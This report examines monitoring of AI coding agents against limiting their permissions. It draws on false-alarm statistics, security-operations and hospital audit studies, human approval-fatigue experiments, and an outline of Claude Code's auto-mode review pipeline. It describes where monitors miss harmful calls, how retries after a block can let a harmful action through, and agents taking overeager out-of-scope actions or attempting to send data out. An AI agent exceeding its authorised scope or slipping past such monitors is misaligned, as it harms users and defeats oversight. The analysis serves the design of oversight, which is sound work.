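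When the monitor reviews every call in the fleet, staff spend about 40 hours checking 482 false alarms for each harmful call they catch. As a rough test, this is worthwhile only if the average harmful call would do more damage than losing 40 hours of staff time. At the boundary, there are 69 false alarms per catch, so the threshold drops to about 6 hours.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines how many false alarms a monitor may raise. A team of three people can check about 288 alarms a day. If the monitor covers only the boundary, the team can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If it covers all one million calls, the rate has to be below 0.03%, which requires raising the threshold and missing more harmful calls.

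Some monitors can't reach such a low rate at any setting. For example, if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless actions, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%. An overloaded team may still have to raise its thresholds. Lee, Fan and colleagues warned in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that real attacks then go unnoticed, and that an attacker can cause the overload on purpose by flooding the detector.

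Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that read a model's internal activity. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Another monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

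Gao gives a formula for the minimum data needed to choose an alarm threshold with confidence. To be 95% sure that at most 5% of harmless cases will set off an alarm, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, meeting Axelsson's standard of at most 1 alarm per 100,000 harmless cases would take about 300,000 cases. Those cases must also resemble the ones the monitor will later check, which is hard to ensure if an agent with broad permissions keeps getting new kinds of work.

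### False alarms over a whole task

Even a low false-alarm rate per call adds up over a long task. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a task with 100 reviewed calls would have a 33% chance. If only seven of those calls crossed a sandbox boundary and needed review, the chance would be about 3%.

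Adding more monitors has a similar effect. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless cases, together sent 47% of those cases to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the seven mostly flagged different harmless cases. The benchmark's developers set one limit for the combined score instead of a separate limit for each detector.

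### Who deals with the alarms

The staff hours in the fleet example are an upper estimate for products that return most blocks to the agent. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic says a false positive therefore usually leads to a single retry. In the OpenAI sample, the agent found another way after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At the same rates, the sandboxed fleet would produce about 700 denials a day, and 300 of them would lead to questions for users. Answering these would take 25 hours a day at five minutes each.

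Low precision is much easier to tolerate when the agent automatically retries after a block, so the argument from Axelsson's paper is weaker for blocking monitors of this kind. Retries don't help with the harmful calls that a monitor misses, and they can give a blocked harmful action another chance to get through. If a monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three attempts, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a monitor that blocks a command once is likely to block a similar one. Auto mode also hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

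Having a model review every call takes computing power and time. If each review delayed an agent by one second, a million reviews a day would add 278 hours of waiting across the fleet, compared with 20 hours for reviewing only the 72,000 boundary calls. Auto mode reduces both by letting agents read files and edit the project without review, and by using the slower second stage only for calls that the first stage flags, which would be about 85,000 of the fleet's million calls. Anthropic says the reviews add a small number of tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) per call. In August 2026 it stopped charging subscribers on several plans for these tokens.

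### Expected loss

Counting harmful calls treats a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database as equal. A better measure adds up the damage from each type of harmful action:

expected loss = the sum, over all action types, of attempts × miss rate × damage

Here, "attempts" means those that would succeed if no monitor intervened. The miss rate can differ between types of attempt. For example, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out.

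Permissions affect how many attempts can succeed and how much damage each one does. If the ticket agent can't delete customers, no deletion can succeed. If it can delete one record at a time but not a whole table, attempts may continue, but each does less damage. A blocking monitor lowers the miss rate, which would be 100% without it. An alerting monitor reduces the damage only if someone can respond in time. Clear instructions can also reduce attempts. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran their tasks with the authorised scope written into the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

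Suppose that 99 in every 100 of the fleet's harmful calls take an hour to repair, and the other wipes a customer database that takes 5,000 hours to restore. With 10 harmful calls a day and a monitor that misses 17% of them, the expected repair time is about 87 hours a day. Nearly all of it comes from the database, which the company would lose about once every 59 days. Halving the monitor's miss rate would cut the expected repair time to 43 hours a day. Removing the permission to wipe the database would cut it to 1.7 hours, and a monitor would need a miss rate of 0.33% to do as well.

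The numbers in such a calculation are usually guesses. Lee and colleagues recommended comparing rough magnitudes, because trying to put an exact value on every factor tends to mislead. On their scale, an attacker gaining full control of a machine did 100 points of damage and took 40 to 60 points of effort to handle. A simple network scan did 2 points of damage and took 5 points of effort, so they advised only logging it.

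As long as the fleet's agents can wipe the database, the monitor prevents about 423 hours of expected loss a day, which justifies spending 334 hours checking alarms. Once the company removes that permission, the monitor prevents only about 8 hours of expected loss a day. Paying 42 people to check its alarms would no longer make sense, but a monitor that simply sent the agent back to try again might still be worth running.

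## What happened in security operations when detection stood in for prevention?

Organisations relied on alarms to catch misuse long before they had AI agents. Many have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates security alarms. Researchers have interviewed these teams, counted their alarms and tested their judgement. None of this research isolates the effect of detection, because every SOC works alongside passwords, firewalls and other barriers. The closest case to broad, monitored access comes from hospitals, where staff could open records outside their normal permissions and auditors were supposed to check the log afterwards.

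### What analysts call a false alarm

In a typical security operations center (SOC), detection tools produce alerts, and a central system combines related alerts into alarms for an analyst to check. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers and then interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often reported a security event when there hadn't been one, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four didn't.

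The figure in the title is the impression of one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Other people's impressions varied. One survey respondent said that 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, while another said 50 in every 200.

The interviews also showed that most of the 99% were not errors by the software. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the software correctly detected something that the organisation had a good reason to allow. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will set off many alarms at a company that knowingly runs old versions. An example of a false alarm came from a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers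 use, so every sale set off an alarm about an attack on the database. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because the rule couldn't distinguish these sales from a real attack.

A monitor for AI agents can have both problems. If it flags a bulk deletion that the user asked for, the alarm is a benign trigger, and detecting bulk deletions more accurately wouldn't prevent it.

SOC analysts often lacked the background knowledge to recognise when harmless activity had set off an alarm. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks depend on what those customers share, and some never see a network diagram. An engineer at one such firm said most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm,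 so they reported many doubtful ones.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, and five of the seven SOCs were in the UK, so their results may not be typical. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. The two findings may be compatible if the people in the earlier study didn't count benign triggers as false positives.

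*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, cites research suggesting that rules that match too much are a bigger concern than threats that no rule covers. Many security operations centers handle the excess alerts with software that sorts, ranks or merges them. The paper borrows the term "end of pipe" solution for this approach, since the imprecise rules keep producing the alerts.

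### 115 million alerts and 11 attacks

Interviews can't establish how many alarms matter. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted them at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a nine-member SOC. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring software, covering 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. They also had the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Only 11 of those happened in the years the alerts cover, so any comparison between alerts and attacks rests on few cases.

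Until August 2020, the SOC received about 135,000 alerts a day. It then introduced a router that automatically blocks the network addresses behind certain alerts. From December 2020, there were about 25,000 alerts a day, and the router handled 45% of them. That left roughly 13,800 a day for people. If all nine members had spent eight hours every day on these alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each. Analysts can dismiss many similar alerts together, but they could not have investigated each one individually.

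The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The precision of these alerts depends on whether the SOC is looking for all attacks or only successful ones. About 1 alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, but more than 1 in 4 came from an attack of some kind. Nearly all the failed attacks were scans, in which someone checks large numbers of machines for a way in. The software correctly flagged them, but they left the SOC with nothing to repair.

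Even the figure of 1 in 13,000 makes successful attacks look easier to find than they were. A single noisy intrusion caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks in that period, according to slides by Yang, Chen and colleagues. The other two attacks caused 12 alerts and 1 alert. For the earlier period, the slides compare one attack's 22 alerts with a total of 163,878, and another's 18 with a total of 124,154.

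Four of the 11 attacks set off no alert in the monitoring software, a miss rate of 36%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 69%. Programs that watch individual machines may have caught some of the four, but the researchers had no access to those alerts. But the 11 are only the attacks that somebody discovered, and some of the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could come from intrusions that nobody has noticed.

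Sorting the alerts was slow because the centre had not documented all the harmless activity that could trigger them. The researchers went through each type of alert with two SOC analysts to identify those with an innocent explanation. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router.

The centre's network is unusually open because outside researchers need to connect to it from all over the world. A company with a strict firewall would probably get a different mix of alerts, but it should still face the same basic problem, since legitimate and malicious activity can look alike on any network where people do varied work.

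### A break-in through an account with no password

The intrusion that set off 1,101 alerts shows what monitoring can achieve when an attacker's activity is easy to notice. In November 2021, someone connected to an internet-exposed database at the centre, which had an account with no password. The attacker got in at 3:42 a.m. and by 3:44 had downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious. The server then began scanning other organisations' machines and trying passwords on them.

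The monitoring software raised no alert before or during the break-in. Its first alert came at 3:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. The server set off 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine at the centre. An analyst noticed and cut off the server at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. Meanwhile, the router automatically blocked the attacker's scans of the centre's other machines.

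Monitoring probably prevented much damage here, but it worked because the attacker was conspicuous. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that the intrusion would have been hard to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in. About a month earlier, the same address had scanned the centre on five days and triggered five alerts, too few to attract attention.

Either a password on the account or a closed port would have stopped this route in. The centre did block outside access to the database software on certain servers at about six that evening. Until then it had in effect been depending on the monitor instead of securing the account, although nobody had decided to do so, and nobody knew this until an attacker used the account.

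### How long attacks went unnoticed

According to Yang, Chen and colleagues, the SOC detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened. But the SOC's reports give a starting time for only 54% of the attacks, so the detection delay can't be calculated for the rest. The attacks that are hardest to date may well be the ones that went unnoticed longest, and the reports don't include attacks that nobody found.

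Detection also followed the working day, even though the SOC operates around the clock. Attacks began more often outside office hours, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The researchers found no evidence that attackers were choosing quiet hours, and some may just have lived in other time zones.

Working out what an attacker had done took much longer than noticing the attack. For the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates, investigations lasted 53 days on average and 253 days at most. About two-thirds of the reports that named investigators listed more than one. Relying on a monitor therefore creates work after correct alarms as well as false ones, and preventing an attack avoids both.

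Same-day detection helps against an intruder who needs weeks to find anything valuable, but it helps much less against one who can act within minutes, as the database attacker did.

### The alarm at Target

In 2013, attackers got into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million detection system that Target had bought a few months earlier detected the malicious software and raised a high-risk alarm. A security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

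This case shows that detection and response can fail separately. The detection system raised an alarm, but the staff set it aside, and customers were no safer. The case doesn't establish that the cause was alert fatigue, the decline in attention of analysts who handle too many alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the staff might have been sceptical of the alarm, and they don't say how many other alarms the team was handling or why it set this one aside. They also don't say what access the attackers used, so the case doesn't show whether narrower permissions would have prevented the theft.

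The disabled deletion function may offer the more general lesson. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms and fear disrupting the business. Besides wasting analysts' time, false alarms can therefore lead an organisation to switch a monitor from blocking actions to only raising alarms, so the outcome depends on whoever reads them.

The supercomputing centre took the opposite approach with its router and accepted a fair number of mistakes. About 39% of the 6.5 million alerts that the router acted on were benign triggers. Many benign triggers at the centre were scans by outsiders testing its security, and blocking a scan does little harm. A false block on a shop's payment system would do much more harm. An automatic response is easiest to justify where a wrong block does little harm, and the same should be true of a monitor that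 blocks an agent's actions.

### How well do analysts judge the alarms they read?

Most alarms are harmless, and *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well people find the few that aren't. The participants were 12 full-time analysts at a security operations center (SOC) in the German-speaking countries. The researchers picked six cases from the SOC's own past alarms, two of them real threats. The analysts had half an hour, with their normal tools, to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down why.

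The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%), but they explained only 22 of those decisions correctly. They gave wrong or vague explanations for another 35 and none for the remaining three. In one case, the firewall had allowed some traffic under a special rule for developers. Eleven analysts recognised the alarm as false, but only one could say why, and some admitted that the traffic had just felt normal.

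The explanations matter because a colleague can't check a decision based on a feeling, and the SOC can't turn it into a rule that prevents the same false alarm from recurring. But the researchers marked strictly, rejecting answers that repeated the name of the alarm or said that everything was normal, and people who are short of time may know more than they write down.

Neither experience nor confidence guaranteed a good explanation. An analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. Several people complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the SOC's database of machines. The analysts who did best compared several log fields and looked up machines in the database. One of the weakest analysts finished in 18 minutes without examining details such as network addresses.

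The overall score of 83% obscures the most serious errors, in which analysts dismissed real threats as false alarms. This happened in four of the 24 decisions about the two real threats, a connection to an attacker's server and a malicious script. Analysts got 19 of the others right and skipped one. The SOC's software had already blocked the connection and isolated the script, so analysts may have felt safe dismissing them.

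On the false alarms, analysts made 41 correct decisions, wrongly treated five as real and skipped two. Like an automated detector, a person who checks alarms has a false-positive rate, in this case about 11%. If analysts made errors at these rates on a queue in which 1 alarm in 1,000 was real, fewer than 1% of the alarms they passed on would be real. This is a rough illustration, because Moosmann and colleagues chose some of the cases for their difficulty and tested only one SOC.

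One of the six cases may be mislabeled. The paper lists a large volume of traffic from Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have produced this traffic and the alarm was a true one. Without that case, 51 of 60 decisions were correct, or 85%, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

The test was easier than the job in some ways. A third of the cases were real threats, the analysts had about five minutes for each case, and they knew that researchers would mark every answer. On the job, an analyst who has just dismissed several hundred harmless alarms has less reason to look carefully at the next one.

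### Can better software rescue the analysts?

Alarm overload can be avoided. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model detected all 592 known attacks in the data with two false positives. If other organisations could achieve this, analysts would have time to investigate every alarm properly.

The result is limited because the model only combines alerts from other tools. It can rank an attack higher if some of those tools detected it, but it can't find an attack that all of them missed. At the supercomputing centre, it would have missed the four attacks that set off no network alert, unless another source had detected them.

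Yang, Chen and colleagues also tried ranking machines by how rare their alerts were. All three attacks they examined this way stood out. The approach makes sense because the intrusion through the open database caused a combination of alerts that a machine would hardly ever produce in normal use. But three cases are too few to tell how many harmless machines an analyst would have to check alongside the compromised ones.

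Both methods need a stable picture of normal behaviour. An AI agent with a narrow job can provide one. If an agent that summarises tickets starts exporting customer records, for example, the change is easy to spot. An agent with broad access and a new task every hour is harder to compare with its own past behaviour. Giving an agent more access can therefore make it harder to monitor, even if it never misuses that access.

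### Hospital records and the audit that nobody could finish

Hospitals have an unusually good reason to allow broad access, because an unconscious patient may die if a doctor can't open their record. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Fabbri and LeFevre, adds that it is hard to specify in advance who will need which record and to keep those rules up to date. Hospitals therefore often log who opened what, hoping to catch misuse later.

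The University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access records in one week. Fabbri and LeFevre write that hospitals commonly examined such logs by hand after a complaint, or monitored the records of famous patients. These practices did little to protect an ordinary patient from a neighbour who worked at the hospital, unless the patient already suspected something.

Norwegian hospitals gave staff normal permissions but let them override these by giving a reason, and the hospitals could audit the overrides. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs and concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

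According to a summary of the study hosted by the University of Waterloo, the logs covered eight hospitals in March 2006, and there were two kinds of override. One, called actualisation, opened a patient's record after the user chose one of eight ready-made reasons or wrote their own. Only 8% of the reasons were self-written. The other, emergency access, opened a single document and always required a written reason. Staff used it too rarely for the researchers to analyse, probably because few people had it.

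*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 12,300 staff, or 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open patients' records. They did this for roughly half of 100,000 patients.

Auditing the overrides turned out to be infeasible. Rostad and Edsberg blamed the size of the log and its ready-made reasons, from which an auditor could learn almost nothing about a particular case. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a report from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, used simulation to reach a similar conclusion for a large hospital, where a complete audit was infeasible and checking even a few per cent of the overrides would have been a very large job.

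None of these sources counts how many overrides were improper, so they don't show that patients were harmed. The log may also have deterred snooping, since employees who knew that the hospital recorded every access also knew they could lose their jobs. Monitoring can deter people even when nobody reads most of the log, but it is much less clear that it would deter an AI agent.

Rostad and Edsberg looked through the log for recurring reasons for overrides and suggested adding the access that staff regularly needed to their normal permissions. They also thought that far fewer people should be able to override the limits. These changes would leave a shorter list of unusual overrides, which an auditor would have some chance of reading. The organisation would then be using its monitoring to correct the permissions rather than to make up for them indefinitely.

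Software can also shorten the list. Fabbri and LeFevre generated explanations for why someone had opened a record, so that auditors could concentrate on the unexplained accesses. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of such systems, reports that the explanations covered more than 94% of accesses. At exactly 94% coverage, 240,000 of Michigan's 4 million weekly records would still have been unexplained. Reading them at one minute each would take 4,000 hours a week, the full working time of 100 people. An explanation also shows only that someone had a plausible reason to open the record, and an employee who opened it out of curiosity may have one too.

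### Do organisations that prevent attacks do better than those that watch for them?

SOC studies describe the problems of monitoring but don't compare it with prevention. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review by Woods and Seymour, comes closer to making that comparison. They collected 18 studies that linked real organisations' security measures to outcomes such as insurance claims or infected machines. The studies used different methods, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

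Among the measures associated with fewer or cheaper incidents, managing the attack surface came first and installing security updates quickly came second. The attack surface is everything an outsider could try to attack, and an organisation can reduce it by closing unused network ports or switching off features it doesn't need. Monitoring was also associated with fewer or cheaper incidents, but the evidence for it was weaker.

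The most direct comparison comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which linked companies' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. Companies that did not harden their systems (remove unnecessary features and tighten settings) were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as those that did. The ratio was 2.92 for managing privileged access (controlling who holds powerful accounts) and 2.23 for monitoring individual machines. General logging and monitoring ranked fourth, and intrusion detection systems ranked in the middle of the list.

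This ranking seems to favour structural constraints, but it isn't conclusive because Marsh looked at one measure at a time. A company that hardens its systems probably also has a larger security team, better backups and a good monitor, so some of the benefit attributed to hardening probably comes from those. Woods and Seymour found an example of this problem in another study. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover its files, so it was more likely a sign of a well-run organisation.

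Attack surface also depends partly on size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A hosting company can't get rid of most of its addresses and domains to become safer, so the strength of this predictor overstates how much an organisation can gain by acting on it.

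Monitoring may rank lower because researchers have studied it less. Anyone can scan a company's network from outside and see which ports are open, but a scan won't show whether the company has a competent SOC. Only two of the 18 studies measured monitoring, both by questionnaire. In the second, by IBM, all four types of monitoring were associated with cheaper data breaches. Identity and access management was too, but ranked only twelfth among the measures that reduced costs. IBM measured the cost of breaches that had happened, not how likely breaches were, so its ranking doesn't contradict Marsh's.

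Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, many of them from insurers and brokers, and none of the eleven went through conventional academic peer review. Woods and Seymour, who reported no conflict of interest, were somewhat reassured that the results favoured routine maintenance over commercial products.

The ranking is also limited as a guide for AI agents because attack surface concerns how an outsider gets in, while least privilege concerns what someone can do once inside. The review's closest match to least privilege is managing privileged access, where Marsh's ratio of 2.92 is only moderately higher than the 2.23 for monitoring machines. Without margins of error, the gap is weak evidence that limiting access works better than monitoring.

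Organisations also tend to improve detection and prevention at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2010 and 2011, the supercomputing centre added logging and monitoring, hired more security staff and introduced two-factor authentication. Successful attacks then became less common. Yang, Chen and colleagues credit the new security measures in their slides, but acknowledge in their paper that other causes, such as changes in attackers' behaviour, could explain the fall. Even if the upgrade was responsible, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the monitoring and how much from the stricter logins. A study by Gandal and colleagues, which Woods and Seymour include, has the same problem. Attacks affected 80% of organisations without a set of six simple measures and 42% of those with it, but the six included both strong passwords and software that detects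 attacks.

### Intruders with valid credentials

Defenders of monitoring can reply that prevention can't stop an intruder who logs in as a real employee, because every request passes the permission check if the employee is allowed to make it. Only a person or tool that watches behaviour can notice that the account has started to download files at three in the morning from another country. Over 20 years, intruders most often got into the supercomputing centre by using the credentials of a valid account.

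Prevention can do more here than the reply suggests. Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. A similar study of Google accounts found that device-based authentication stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones. Microsoft and Google were evaluating their own products. Marsh found only a small benefit across whole organisations (a ratio of 1.44), perhaps because companies often introduce the measure inconsistently. Still, a stolen password is much less useful to a thief who also needs the owner's phone, and narrow permissions limit what the thief can do with any account they take over.

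These measures don't help against people who misuse their own accounts. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's records has the right password, the right phone and often the right permission, because the neighbour could be a patient tomorrow. A hospital can't remove that access without endangering someone, so the log is the only defence left, even though nobody can read all of it. Detection is indispensable in such cases, but that doesn't make it reliable. When someone used an internal account at the supercomputing centre to mine cryptocurrency, the monitoring software raised a single alert, which the slides compare with a total of 24,921.

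An AI agent always works with valid credentials, as the nurse did, so a second login step can't distinguish its proper actions from its improper ones.

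## Do human or AI reviewers catch the dangerous request among routine ones?

An AI agent's credentials are always valid, so a reviewer has to judge each action by what it would do and whether the user wanted it. The reviewer is often the user, who may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. The resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the option of having an AI model review actions instead of the user, and Anthropic has tested people and a model on the same dangerous commands.

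### One dangerous command per session

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to code in a test environment that contained none of their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

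The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the AI reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), so adding these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all permission prompts. These figures come from different groups, but a person who blocked 5% of clearly dangerous commands and 3% of all prompts would barely be distinguishing dangerous requests from routine ones.

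The testers were probably less careful than usual because nothing in the environment belonged to them and a wrong click had no consequences for them. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own database may well look more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and real dangers are often less obvious than the ones in this test. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for developers at work.

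Fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who approve quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached the dangerous one late may have been hastier from the start.

Auto mode's 89% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same sessions, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones it used. Still, auto mode's catch rate was more than six times the testers', and these weaknesses are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

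### Why people approve nearly everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Auto mode passes 99.6% of ordinary calls, and that doesn't show that it fails to check them.

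Asking people provides better evidence. *Options, Not Clicks*, a study of a new permission system, found when screening its 16 participants that only 3 read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly notes of its own interviews that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that learned its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn the wrong ones.

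Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to spot a dangerous request, and showing fewer prompts wouldn't fix that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

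People respond very differently to plans, which Claude Code can write before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of them. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the whole task rather than one command. But rejecting a plan usually isn't a security decision. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation gives the option as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Many of the rejections are presumably disagreements about design. The 39% rate shows that people engage with plans, but nobody has tested whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

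An organisation can check whether its own reviewers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's test at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer catches them. The results could also help set a limit on each reviewer's workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer's reliability depends on workload, but its curve is simulated, and it calls for a study that fits the curve to data from real people. Anthropic's 17% and 5% give only two rough points on such a curve.

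### Rules that users write in advance

A user could write rules before the agent starts instead of answering prompts one by one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

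The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
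| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when prompted about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI model, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, but excluding them gave a similar result.

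The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide when prompted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both actions that involved private information were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything participants had requested. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead, perhaps because they couldn't know that in advance. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had previously said the assistant should never take.

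Yan's experiment can't show why the rules group approved so often when prompted. The groups' approval rates also aren't strictly comparable, because people in the rules group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

Filtering prompts with an AI model didn't make participants better at rejecting actions they hadn't requested, which matters for any product that uses AI to reduce the number of prompts. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to participants, along with only three necessary ones. Participants still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

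Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since a user can decide on the spot to buy travel insurance. In the group asked to approve or reject each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call lowers the group's approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%.

These participants also did far better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and 7 of the 18 actions were unrequested. Someone supervising a coding agent reads technical commands, sees far more of them, and may go weeks without meeting a harmful one. The tasks and people also differ, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

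### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode doesn't send every tool call to a model. As of November 2026, Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides what happens. With some special cases left out, it works like this:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow-rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip review.
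2. Actions on a built-in allowlist, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is that developers can inspect such edits later in their version-control system, which records changes to files.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no.
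4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the second check also comes out against the action, Claude Code blocks it and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

An agent running overnight in a script may have no user to prompt. Claude Code used to end the session at that point, but it now skips the blocked action and lets the agent keep working.

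The reviewing model bases its decision on the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results, either of which could mislead it. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks for such work and passes the result to the model. A separate program scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

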